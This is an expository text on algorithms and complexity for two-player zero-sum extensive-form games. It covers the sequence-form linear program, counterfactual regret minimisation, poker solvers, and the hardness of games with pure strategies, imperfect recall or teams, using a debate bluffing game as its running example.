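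Most of these strategies differ from one another only in how they treat one or two of the qualities. The sequence form avoids this repetition by describing a strategy through the probabilities of short lists of moves. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, credit I. V. Romanovskii with finding it first, in 1962. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel found it independently and in 1994 published an efficient algorithm based on it.

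A sequence is the list of a player's own moves on the way to some position, including the information set at which the player made each move. For a given behaviour strategy, let $x(\sigma)$ be the product of the probabilities of the moves in the sequence $\sigma$. Chance moves and the opponent's moves don't enter into it. If the player has perfect recall, every position in an information set $I$ has the same sequence $\sigma_I$ leading to it. The numbers $x(\sigma)$ then satisfy

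$$x(\varnothing) = 1, \qquad \sum_a x(\sigma_I a) = x(\sigma_I) \ \text{ for every information set } I, \qquad x \ge 0.$$

Game theorists call these equations flow constraints because the probability of arriving at $I$ divides among the actions there. If one sequence can lead to several information sets, each set receives the sequence's full probability, because chance or the opponent determines which set the player reaches. In the bluffing game, debater 1's empty sequence leads to both the set where the argument is sound and the set where it is unsound.

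Conversely, any numbers that satisfy the constraints come from a behaviour strategy, which plays action $a$ at $I$ with probability $x(\sigma_I a)/x(\sigma_I)$. A player needs one variable for each action at each information set, plus one for the empty sequence. Debater 1 has five variables in the example and 61 in the version with 30 qualities.

For each leaf $z$, let $c(z)$ be the product of the chance probabilities on the path to it, and let $\sigma(z)$ and $\tau(z)$ be the two players' sequences. If $x$ and $y$ describe the players' strategies, player 1's expected payoff is

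$$\sum_z c(z)\,u(z)\,x(\sigma(z))\,y(\tau(z)) = x^\top A\, y.$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. If we wrote the payoff using the probabilities of single moves, it would contain a long product for every leaf, but the sequence variables already contain those products.

The shooter who forgets the first pick shows why the method needs perfect recall. The shooter's later information set has two different sequences leading to it, "left" and "right". The flow constraints still hold, but they no longer suffice, because the shooter must also kick left with the same probability after either pick. In sequence variables, this means

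$$x(\text{left, left})\; x(\text{right}) = x(\text{right, left})\; x(\text{left}).$$

This equation multiplies unknowns, so a linear program can't contain it.

### One linear program for both players

Player 1 wants the $x$ that maximises the minimum of $x^\top A y$ over all of player 2's strategies. A linear-programming solver can't solve this directly, because the objective multiplies two unknowns, $x$ and $y$. For a fixed $x$, however, finding player 2's best reply is a linear program in $y$ alone. *Scalability-enhancing techniques* (Farina, 2023) replaces this inner minimisation with its dual, which is a maximisation with the same optimal value. The two maximisations then merge into one.

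The dual has a variable $v_I$ for each of player 2's information sets and a variable $v_0$ for the whole game. The combined program maximises $v_0$ subject to player 1's flow constraints and one inequality for each of player 2's sequences $\tau$:

$$v_{I(\tau)} \;\le\; (A^\top x)(\tau) + \sum_{J \text{ directly after } \tau} v_J.$$

Here $I(\tau)$ is the information set at which player 2 makes the last move of $\tau$, and for the empty sequence the left side is $v_0$. The term $(A^\top x)(\tau)$ collects the payoffs at leaves where $\tau$ is player 2's complete sequence. The sum is over the information sets where player 2 can move next after $\tau$. The inequalities amount to backward induction over player 2's information sets, with player 1's strategy still unknown.

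In the bluffing game, let $s$ and $b$ be the probabilities that debater 1 asserts a sound and an unsound argument. After we replace the withdrawal variables by $1-s$ and $1-b$, the program is

$$\text{maximise } v_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_0 \le v_1 - \tfrac12(1-s) - \tfrac12(1-b), \quad v_1 \le \tfrac12(s+b), \quad v_1 \le s - b,$$

with $s$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The first inequality accounts for withdrawals, and the other two for debater 2's accepting and challenging. At the optimum, $s = 1$, $b = 1/3$, $v_1 = 2/3$ and $v_0 = 1/3$. Solving the dual of the combined program gives debater 2's strategy.

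The program is about as large as the tree, because each leaf adds at most one entry to $A$ and each action adds only a variable or an inequality. Any polynomial-time method for linear programs, including the strongly polynomial one of 2026, therefore solves two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in tree size. A debate in which each debater has private knowledge is still such a game, so it can be solved within the same bound, even though private knowledge rules out the simple division into a matrix and separate argumentation trees.

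But the solution can contain foolish moves. In an example by Miltersen and Sørensen, player 1 may end the game at once with no payment or offer player 2 \$1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 can only lose money by making the offer, so the game's value is 0. The software package Gambit, using the sequence-form algorithm, returned an equilibrium in which player 2 would answer "yes", which is wrong 51 times out of 52. Player 2 loses nothing by this plan if player 1 never makes the offer, but will probably miss the \$1,000 if player 1 makes it by mistake.

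Miltersen and Sørensen remove such moves by requiring each player to keep a small minimum probability of reaching every information set. The minimum is $\epsilon^d$ for a set that comes after $d$ of the player's own moves. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to 0, the solutions converge to optimal strategies that also respond sensibly to the opponent's mistakes. They show how to compute this limit in polynomial time.

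### Counterfactual regret minimisation

For very large trees, even a linear program of the same size takes too much time or memory, so software usually learns by playing against itself. As in a matrix game, the players' average strategies are close to optimal if both have low regret. But a tree has exponentially many fixed strategies, so a learner can't track its regret against each one. In 2007, Martin Zinkevich and colleagues solved this problem with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which keeps a separate regret total for each action at each information set.

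Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, describe a round of CFR in four steps:

1. A pass down the tree computes the probability of reaching each position under the current strategies.
2. A pass up the tree computes the value of each action. For player $i$, the value of action $a$ at information set $I$ is
$$v(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, U(h,a),$$
where $U(h,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff after playing $a$ at position $h$, and $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves that lead to $h$.
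3. The algorithm adds $v(I,a) - v(I)$ to the regret total $R(I,a)$, where $v(I)$ is the average of the action values under the current strategy.
4. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret total, counting negative totals as 0. If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

Step 2 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching $I$, which is why the values are called "counterfactual". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that omitting this probability keeps the updates from vanishing at rarely reached information sets. With perfect recall, the omitted factor is the same at every position in $I$, so leaving it out doesn't change which actions look better.

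In the bluffing game, suppose both debaters start by choosing at random. A bluff then earns −1/2 on average and a withdrawal −1, so debater 1 always bluffs in the second round. Challenging did better for debater 2, so debater 2 always challenges in that round. Debater 1's probability of bluffing in the first four rounds is 1/2, 1, 1/4 and 0. Over many rounds, the average of these probabilities approaches the optimal 1/3. In games with several moves per player, the average must weight each round's choice at $I$ by the player's own probability of reaching $I$ in that round.

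### Why separate learners are enough

To see why low regret at each information set gives low regret overall, compare the current strategy with any fixed strategy $x^*$. We can turn one into the other by changing the player's choice at one information set at a time, from the root down. Each change alters the payoff by the local gain at that set, multiplied by the probability $x^*(\sigma_I)$ that the fixed strategy makes the moves leading there. Summing over all rounds gives the inequality that Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, attribute to Zinkevich and colleagues:

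$$\text{total regret against } x^* \;\le\; \sum_I x^*(\sigma_I)\, \mathrm{Reg}_I(T),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_I(T)$ is the largest regret total at $I$ after $T$ rounds.

The rule in step 4 keeps each local regret small. Let $R_+$ be the list of regret totals at $I$ with negative ones set to 0, and let $g$ be the list of amounts added in one round. The player's choice is proportional to $R_+$, and the amounts in $g$ average to 0 under that choice, so $R_+ \cdot g = 0$. The squared length of $R_+$ therefore grows by at most $\|g\|^2$ per round. With $n$ actions and amounts of at most $\Delta$ in size, this gives

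$$\mathrm{Reg}_I(T) \le \Delta\sqrt{nT}.$$

Dividing by $T$ shows that the average strategies approach optimal play at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. Each further decimal digit of accuracy can take a hundred times as many rounds, whereas a linear program can give an exact answer. But each round takes only time linear in the size of the tree. Monte Carlo CFR makes rounds faster by visiting a random sample of the tree and using unbiased estimates of the payoffs. Farina bounds the extra regret from sampling, which with high probability also grows only like $\sqrt T$.

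### Faster versions

Practical solvers rarely use the original algorithm. Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ (2014) resets negative regret totals to 0 after every round, so an action that did badly early on can quickly come back into use. It also updates the players in turn and gives later rounds more weight in the average strategy. It is much faster in practice, although *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) notes that its worst-case guarantee is still $1/\sqrt T$.

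Predictive CFR+ also uses a forecast of the next round's regrets. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the best method on most benchmark games, but it can converge as slowly as $1/\sqrt T$ even on a 3 × 3 matrix game. They trace this to the length of the regret vector, which acts like an inverse step size. When the vector gets shorter, the player's strategy starts making large jumps, and the opponent's forecasts become unreliable.

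Their own version adjusts the forecasts so that the list never gets shorter, which improves the guarantee to $1/T$ for matrix games. For trees, they prove the same rate if some equilibrium gives each player a positive probability of making the moves that lead to each of their information sets. The bluffing game meets this condition because each debater decides at most once. In longer games the condition can fail. Even when it holds, the constant in the bound can be large if some of those probabilities are tiny. In tests on six small games, including simplified poker, liar's dice and Battleship, no method was consistently best.

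Much of the practical speed comes from updating the players in turn, and nobody has fully explained why. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that alternation routinely makes convergence ten to a hundred times faster. A common explanation is that the second player sees the first player's new strategy, which works like a perfect forecast. Li and Huang tested this on a family of 2 × 2 games by giving the second player the same kind of information only as a temporary forecast, without adding it to the regret totals. The final error was 5 to 154 times as large as with true alternation. They also tested standard versions of three other explanations on 47 matrix games and three small tree games, and none reproduced the effect.

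Other recent work speeds up each round without changing the algorithm. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations for graphics processors. Their program ran up to 3,413 times as fast as the C++ version in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library of games. Li and Huang's GPU-CFR, which computes the tree's fixed structure once in advance, was 30 to 80 times as fast as the best earlier graphics-processor version. On a part of no-limit Texas hold'em with 83,040 information sets, one round of CFR+ took 0.4 milliseconds, so 10,000 rounds would take about four seconds.

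### How large a game computers have solved

Most of the records have been set in poker. Farina reports that Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used linear programming to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion positions, exactly. The full linear program would have had 91 million rows and as many columns. They first merged situations that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as which suit is which. This reduced the program to 1.2 million rows and as many columns without changing the optimal strategies. Solving it still took eight days and 25 gigabytes of memory.

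The best-known result with CFR is for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{18}$ positions. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that their program Cepheus had "essentially solved" it with CFR+, meaning that the remaining error was too small to matter in a lifetime of human play. Kim and Sandholm explain that Cepheus used one computer to handle the game through the second betting round and send probabilities to the others, which handled the later parts and returned values.

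Strong play is possible in much larger games, but it isn't a solution in this sense, because beating every available opponent doesn't show how much a perfect opponent could win. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about $10^{165}$ positions. The program Libratus beat four leading professionals at it over 120,000 hands in January 2017, although no one had solved the game. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the program Ataraxos as vastly superhuman at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

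Programs such as Libratus start from a rough strategy for the whole game and improve it during play for the part of the tree they have reached. This can go wrong in the bluffing game. Suppose a program playing debater 2 recomputes its reply to an assertion, assuming that debater 1 bluffs a third of the time. Both replies then lose 1 on average, so the program may always accept. If debater 1 discovered this, it would assert everything and gain 1 instead of 1/3.

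Farina describes a remedy called re-solving. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent first chooses between entering this part of the tree and taking the payoff that the old strategy would have given them. If debater 2's old strategy was optimal, asserting was worth 5/3 to debater 1 with a sound argument and −1 with an unsound one. Debater 2 must now challenge at least two thirds of the time to keep an unsound argument from earning more than −1, and at most two thirds of the time to keep a sound one from earning more than 5/3. The modified game therefore gives the correct answer, which is to challenge exactly two thirds of the time.

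### Playing without lotteries

Sometimes a player can't or shouldn't randomise. Li and colleagues point out that pure strategies are easier to predict, interpret and verify, which matters for safety-critical systems. In the bluffing game, debater 1 can guarantee 1/3 by bluffing a third of the time, but only 0 with a pure strategy, whether that is always bluffing or never bluffing.

If the game has no chance moves, an optimal pure strategy is easy to find. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, gave a linear-time algorithm in 2007 that works much like backward induction. At the opponent's positions, it takes the smallest value among the positions directly below. At one of the player's own information sets $I$, it computes

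$$\max_a \min_{h \in I} V(h,a),$$

where $V(h,a)$ is the value of the position that follows $h$ when the player chooses $a$. For example, suppose debater 2 secretly prepares one of three objections, and debater 1 then picks one of two arguments. The first argument earns 3, 1 or 2 depending on the objection, and the second earns 5, 0 or 4. Their worst cases are 1 and 0, so debater 1 should pick the first and can guarantee 1.

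The algorithm treats the opponent as if they could see everything. This doesn't affect the result here, because nothing about the game is uncertain once the player has fixed a pure strategy, so an opponent with perfect recall can plan in advance any sequence of replies that an all-seeing opponent would make.

If the player has perfect recall, we can assume the worst position in each information set. The player makes the same moves to reach every position in the set, so the opponent can steer the game to the worst one.

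This argument fails when there are chance moves, because a pure strategy can then lead to many plays, and what the opponent sees affects how well they can respond to each. In the bluffing game, always asserting guarantees 0 against a debater 2 who can't see whether the argument is sound, but only −1/2 against one who can.

With chance moves, finding the best pure strategy is NP-hard. Hansen and colleagues credit Jean Blair and colleagues with the first proof for zero-sum games with perfect recall. Li and colleagues show that the problem remains hard even if one player has perfect information. They use a reduction from Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers $j_1, \ldots, j_n$ add up to a target $k$. The game runs as follows:

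1. Chance picks one of the $n$ numbers, $j$, each with probability $1/n$.
2. Player 1 sees $j$ and decides whether to include it.
3. Player 2, who has seen neither move, picks one of two tests, "too small" or "too large".
4. Under "too small", player 1 gets $nj$ for including the number and 0 for leaving it out. Under "too large", player 1 gets $2k - nj$ for including it and $2k$ for leaving it out.

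A pure strategy for player 1 decides in advance which numbers to include, so it amounts to choosing a subset. If the numbers in the subset add up to $s$, player 1's expected payoff is $s$ under the first test and $2k - s$ under the second. Player 1 can therefore guarantee

$$\max_{\text{subsets}} \min(s,\, 2k - s).$$

The best guarantee with pure strategies equals $k$ if some subset adds up to exactly $k$, and otherwise it is at most $k-1$. A fast algorithm for computing this guarantee would therefore also solve Subset Sum quickly.

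If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11, player 1 can include 3 and 8 and guarantee 11. If the target is 10, no subset works, and the best choice, again 3 and 8, guarantees only 9. The tree has only $7n+1$ positions, so the difficulty lies in coordinating player 1's choices across the chance outcomes. When the numbers are small, a standard method solves Subset Sum quickly by building a table of possible sums, so these particular games are hard only when the numbers have many digits.

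The same game is trivial if player 1 may randomise. With a target of 10, player 1 can always include 8, include 5 with probability 2/5 and never include 3. The expected sum is exactly 10, so player 1 guarantees 10 under both tests. More generally, player 1 can guarantee $k$ whenever the sum of all the numbers is at least $k$. Randomising makes the problem easier because player 1 can include a fraction of a number on average, as in a linear program, whereas in Subset Sum each number must be either included whole or left out.

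In this game, the player looking for a pure strategy has perfect information. Li and colleagues also give a reversed version, in which player 2 chooses the test first, chance moves next, and player 1 moves last, seeing the number but not the test. Player 2 now has perfect information and player 1 doesn't, but the payoffs for each subset are the same, so the problem is just as hard.

| What the players see | Pure strategies, no chance moves | Pure strategies, chance moves | Lotteries allowed |
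| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both have perfect information | Linear time | Linear time | Linear time |
| Both have perfect recall, but not both have perfect information | Linear time | NP-complete | Polynomial time |

The hard case is in NP because a pure strategy that meets the threshold is a short proof. To check it, a computer fixes player 1's moves and finds player 2's best reply, which takes linear time when player 2 has perfect recall.

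## Forgetting and teams that cannot confer

A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its tree if both players have perfect recall and may randomise. No polynomial-time method is known for games in which a player can forget. In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff. The problem is hard even when that player has no opponent and faces only chance moves.

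A forgetful player is equivalent to a team whose members can't confer, so the theorem also covers bridge partners, colluding poker players and copies of a program that can't exchange messages.

### A logical formula as a team game

The easiest proof starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause contains up to three literals, which are variables or their negations, and is true if at least one of them is true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

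Li and colleagues describe a reduction by Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges (2008) that turns a formula with $n$ clauses into a game for a team of two, here called the picker and the setter:

1. Chance picks one of the clauses, each with probability $1/n$.
2. The picker sees the clause and names one of its literals.
3. The setter learns which variable the literal contains, but not the clause or whether the literal is negated. The setter then makes the variable true or false.
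4. The team gets 1 if this makes the literal true, and 0 otherwise.

With three literals in every clause, the tree has $10n+1$ positions, so a computer can write it out quickly.

A pure strategy for the setter fixes a value for every variable, which is exactly an assignment. The picker's best reply is to name a true literal whenever the clause has one. The team then wins on the clauses that the assignment satisfies and loses on the others, so

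$$\text{value of the game} = \frac{\text{largest number of clauses that one assignment satisfies}}{n}.$$

The value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise every assignment fails at least one clause, and the value is at most $1 - 1/n$. A fast algorithm for deciding whether the team can guarantee 1 would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

With the three clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y", the team always wins if the setter makes both variables true and the picker names x, x and y respectively. If the clause "not x or not y" is added, each of the four possible assignments fails exactly one clause, so the team can win at most three times in four.

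Randomising doesn't help the team, because the expected payoff from choosing randomly among joint plans is an average of their payoffs, which can't exceed the payoff of the best plan. The problem is therefore equally hard for pure, behaviour and mixed strategies.

The game is hard to solve only because the setter can't see the clause. A setter who saw it would make x true for "x or y" and false for "not x or not y", and the team would always win, even with an unsatisfiable formula. A setter who sees only the variable has to give it the same value in every clause, so the team must commit to a complete assignment, although each play tests only one value. Li and colleagues note that the same trick explains why questioning several provers separately is more powerful than questioning one, an idea also used in proposals to cross-examine copies of a debater.

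Another of their games uses the same trick without chance moves. An opponent picks two points in a network, possibly the same point twice, and shows one to each teammate. Each teammate then names one of three colours. To win, they must name the same colour if they were shown the same point and different colours if their points are connected. The team can guarantee a win exactly when the whole network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Deciding whether this is possible is also NP-complete.

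Approximate answers can be just as hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues note that, by a theorem of Johan Håstad, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where the player can reach a target payoff from games where the player falls short of it by a constant $\epsilon$, for any $\epsilon$ below 1/8. The clause game shows where the 1/8 comes from. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. The team can therefore win at least 7/8 of the time in any such game, but it is hard to decide whether it can do much better.

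### One forgetful side or two

With an opponent, the complexity depends on which side forgets. The table shows the complexity of deciding whether a player's maxmin value reaches a threshold when no player is absent-minded. It follows Li and colleagues' summary of earlier work. Where behaviour strategies can make the value irrational, the class membership results allow for an exponentially small error.

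| | Opponent has perfect recall | Opponent forgets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player has perfect recall | P | coNP-complete |
| Player forgets | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for behaviour strategies, $\Delta_2^P$-complete for mixed strategies |

If the player is the only one who forgets, the problem is in NP because a good strategy serves as a short proof, as with pure strategies under perfect recall. A mixed strategy could randomize over exponentially many plans, but there is always an equivalent one that uses at most one more plan than the tree has leaves.

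If only the opponent forgets, the roles are reversed. By the minimax theorem, the player misses the threshold exactly when the opponent has a lottery that keeps the payoff below the threshold. This lottery is a short proof that the answer is "no".

Removing chance moves doesn't make any of these cases easier. For pure strategies under perfect recall, by contrast, the problem is NP-complete with chance moves and takes linear time without them.

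When both sides forget, it matters whether teammates share a random signal. Suppose an opponent, instead of chance, picks one of the four clauses above. With pure strategies, the team can't guarantee any chance of winning, because the opponent can pick the clause that is false under the setter's assignment. With behaviour strategies, the setter can toss a coin for each variable, which makes any literal true half the time. The team can't guarantee more than this, since for any probabilities the setter chooses, some clause has two literals that are each true at most half the time. With a mixed strategy, the teammates draw one of the four assignments together before the game, so the picker knows what the setter will do. The team then wins 3/4 of the time whichever clause the opponent picks.

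Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, give an example in which the shared signal acts as a secret code. Chance picks a bit and shows it to one member of a team, who publicly announces 0 or 1. Then a teammate and an opponent each guess the bit. The team gets 1 if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

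Without a shared signal, the opponent learns as much from the announcement as the teammate does. The team wins at most a quarter of the time, by the same calculation as for the shooter who forgets the first pick, so its value is −1/2. If the teammates secretly toss a coin before the game, they can agree to announce the true bit after heads and the opposite after tails. The teammate then always guesses correctly, while the opponent learns nothing and is wrong half the time, which raises the value to 0.

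A shared signal also makes the problem easier in theory. Carminati and colleagues show that even the exact-value problem is in $\Delta_2^P$, the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with a subroutine for NP questions. This class includes NP and coNP and lies inside $\Sigma_2^P$. Their proof relies on mixed strategies. Any average of two mixed strategies is also a mixed strategy, so the minimax theorem holds and the game can be written as a linear program, though one with too many joint plans to list. The ellipsoid method can solve the program without listing them if a subroutine can find a constraint that a proposed solution violates. To find one, the subroutine for NP questions can be used to compute a team's best joint plan against a given mixed strategy.

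Without a shared signal, a team usually can't carry out the average of two strategies. The minimax theorem then fails, and the solver has to answer the original question of whether some strategy does well enough against every reply, which is the typical form of a $\Sigma_2^P$ problem.

A player restricted to pure strategies can face a $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problem even with perfect information, if the opponent is a team and the game has chance moves. Li and colleagues prove this with a game about covering a square board with coloured tiles, where touching edges must match:

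- The player sees a random column and names the tile for that column's square in the bottom row.
- Two opponents each see a random square of the board and name a tile for it, without seeing the player's choice or each other's.
- The opponents pay heavily if they name different tiles for the same square, or a tile that contradicts the player's.

These penalties force the opponents to commit to a single complete board that extends the player's row. The player can guarantee a positive average payoff if and only if some legal bottom row can't be extended to a legal board. If the player could randomise, the problem for such games would drop to coNP-complete.

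### Absent-mindedness and polynomials

Absent-mindedness adds a difficulty that teams don't have, because the player may face the same decision several times without knowing it. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, the driver must take the third of three identical exits to get home, but can't remember how many they have passed. Getting home is worth 6 and every other outcome is worth 0.

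Always leaving and always continuing both earn 0. If the driver continues with probability $c$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

$$6c^2(1-c),$$

which is largest at $c = 2/3$, where it equals 8/9. The square appears because the driver has to continue twice from the same information set.

The expected payoff of any game is a polynomial in the probabilities of the players' actions. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* shows the converse, that every polynomial is the expected payoff of some one-player game. For $3x^2 + 5xy - 8y^2 - 1$, chance picks one of the four terms with equal probability. If it picks $3x^2$, the player must choose "continue" twice at an information set where they do so with probability $x$. Continuing twice gives a payoff of 12, the coefficient times the number of terms, and stopping early gives 0. The other terms work the same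 way.

Without absent-mindedness, no probability appears more than once in a term. If we fix all the probabilities but one, the payoff is a linear function of the remaining one, so we can move it to 0 or 1 without lowering the payoff. Doing this for each probability in turn produces an optimal pure strategy, which is why the one-player problem is in NP.

With absent-mindedness, the best probabilities can lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the exact problem is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$. This class contains the questions of whether real numbers exist that satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. It includes NP and lies inside PSPACE. To see why the games are this hard, take a system of quadratic equations $Q_1 = 0, \ldots, Q_m = 0$ with variables between 0 and 1, and build the game whose payoff is

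$$-\left(Q_1^2 + \cdots + Q_m^2\right).$$

The player can reach a payoff of 0 exactly if the equations have a common solution.

Much of this extra difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. If an exponentially small error is acceptable, the one-player problem is NP-complete even with absent-mindedness, as Tewolde and co-authors showed in 2023.

With two players, exact answers are difficult even without absent-mindedness. Consider the shooter who forgets the first pick, and suppose that a goal on one side is worth $n$ and a goal on the other side 1. With behaviour strategies, the shooter can guarantee

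$$\frac{n}{(\sqrt n + 1)^2}.$$

For $n = 2$ this is $6 - 4\sqrt 2$, or about 0.34. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan rescale such games and let chance choose among them to build a game in which a player can guarantee 0 if and only if $\sqrt{a_1} + \cdots + \sqrt{a_m} \le p$, for given whole numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ and $p$. Nobody knows whether deciding this inequality is in NP, because the sum might agree with $p$ to very many digits before it differs.

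As the shoot-out showed, forgetting can also prevent an equilibrium from existing. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when the most that one player can guarantee equals the least that the other can hold them to. The shooter who forgets the first pick can guarantee only 1/4, but the other player cannot hold them below 1/2. Deciding whether a game has an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as every problem in $\exists\mathbb{R}$. Distinguishing games that have an equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. To prove this, they let one player either stop at once or continue into a part of the tree that includes the shoot-out. The game then has an equilibrium only if that player stops, and whether stopping is the best choice depends on the answer to a hard question about another part of the game.

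One response is to accept a weaker kind of solution, in which the player cannot gain by changing any single decision while keeping the others the same. This definition is ambiguous for an absent-minded driver, who cannot tell the exits apart, because it doesn't settle whether changing the choice at one exit also changes it at the others. Under evidential decision theory, the driver assumes that they will make the same change at every exit, while under causal decision theory they assume that only the present choice changes.

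Suppose the driver plans to leave at every exit. Continuing once leads to the second exit, which is worth nothing, so causal decision theory gives no reason to change the plan. Evidential decision theory does, because continuing at every exit with a probability $c$ strictly between 0 and 1 earns a positive expected payoff of $6c^2(1-c)$. The causal test uses only the slope of this curve, which is 0 at $c = 0$, while the evidential test uses the whole curve.

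Plans that pass the causal test are easier to find. For a lone player, a computer can find one in polynomial time if the allowed error is polynomially small. Tewolde and colleagues prove the same for the evidential test only when the number of actions at each information set is bounded. Without that bound, a polynomial-time method would imply that randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly without ever giving a wrong answer.

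But plans that pass these tests may be poor. Suppose a player picks left or right, then picks again without remembering the first pick. The player gets 100 for picking right twice, 1 for picking left twice, and 0 otherwise. Picking left twice passes both tests, because changing either pick alone would reduce the payoff to 0.

### Kinds of forgetting that stay easy

A player who forgets only their own actions has an easy problem if they may use mixed strategies, because they can work out what they did from the plan they drew at the start. A shooter who has drawn "right both times", for example, doesn't need to remember picking right. A solver can therefore restore the missing memory without changing the value of the game, and then use the linear program for perfect recall. This doesn't work in the clause game, because the setter lacks information about a chance move, which no plan can supply.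 It also doesn't work for behaviour strategies against an opponent, where the problem is NP-hard even if the player forgets only their own actions.

*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) describes games with this kind of forgetting, called A-loss recall, as the largest class of imperfect-recall games previously known to be solvable in polynomial time. It extends the class to other games that a solver can convert into ones with A-loss recall.

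Sometimes the payoffs make forgetting harmless. Suppose a lone player makes two picks, forgets the first before making the second, and gets 1 for each pick of left. If the probabilities of left are $x$ and $y$, the expected payoff is $x + y$, and the player can optimise each pick separately. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* generalises this example. It looks for a variable $x$ that splits the payoff polynomial into

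$$x f_0 + (1-x) f_1 + f_2,$$

where $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ have no variables in common and each can be split further in the same way. A computer can test for this in polynomial time. If the test succeeds, it can build a game with perfect information that has the same payoff polynomial, and solve that instead.

Pure strategies are also easier to find when each one can lead to only a few different plays. Li and colleagues consider a game without chance moves, against an opponent known to follow one of $k$ fixed plans. Any pure strategy then leads to at most $k$ different leaves. A solver can try every combination of $k$ leaves and check whether a single strategy reaches all of them, which takes polynomial time if $k$ is fixed. Gimbert and co-authors have a similar result for a lone player when chance has few possible outcomes. These results do not cover the clause game, which has as many chance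 outcomes as the formula has clauses.

For teams with a shared signal, Carminati and colleagues give an algorithm in which the amount of computation depends on how much the teammates' knowledge differs. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the teammates know. If two poker players collude, the coordinator sees the bets but not the cards, and gives instructions that cover every card a player might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise pass". If the player bets, the coordinator knows the player has a king. The players can follow the coordinator without communicating during play, because they agree on the coordinator's whole strategy in advance and work out each instruction for themselves.

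The coordinator has perfect recall, so the standard methods apply, including counterfactual regret minimisation. The price is the number of possible instructions. With two actions and 12 possible cards, there are already $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ of them. Carminati and colleagues reduce the work by merging situations in which the coordinator has the same beliefs, which leaves a structure with at most

$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1}$$

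connections for each team. Here $|H|$ is the number of positions in the original tree, $b$ is the largest number of actions at any information set, and $k$ measures the difference in knowledge. Roughly speaking, $k$ counts the private situations that the teammates might be in, given what they all know. If $k = 1$, the team has perfect recall. If the players remember their own actions, $b$ almost disappears from the bound, which becomes proportional to $3^k |H|$ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

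They compared their algorithm with column generation, an older method that builds a list of joint plans by repeatedly adding a best reply. In each game, two players form a team against a third. The times are the totals needed to reach an error of 0.0001.

| Game | Positions | $k$ | Coordinator method | Column generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1.6 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
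| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | ran out of memory | 1.4 seconds |
| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2.5 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 seconds | over 6 hours |

The coordinator method solved the largest game in the table in under a minute, but failed on a game with one fortieth as many positions because $k$ was six times as large. The method is far from able to solve real card games. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards, so $k$ can be as high as 2,652. That is tiny compared with the number of positions, but $3^{2652}$ has more than a thousand digits.

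### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect any of the NP-hardness results above. A polynomial-time algorithm for the clause game would still solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and so prove that P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier, which gives a reason to believe that no such algorithm exists, namely that it would also solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. The draft contrasts this with 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to 0. Many researchers believed at the time that 3SUM takes about $n^2$ steps, but a faster method would have led to faster methods for only 15 to 20 other known problems.

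What has changed is how slow an algorithm for 3-SAT must be. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm handles $n$ variables and $m$ clauses in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

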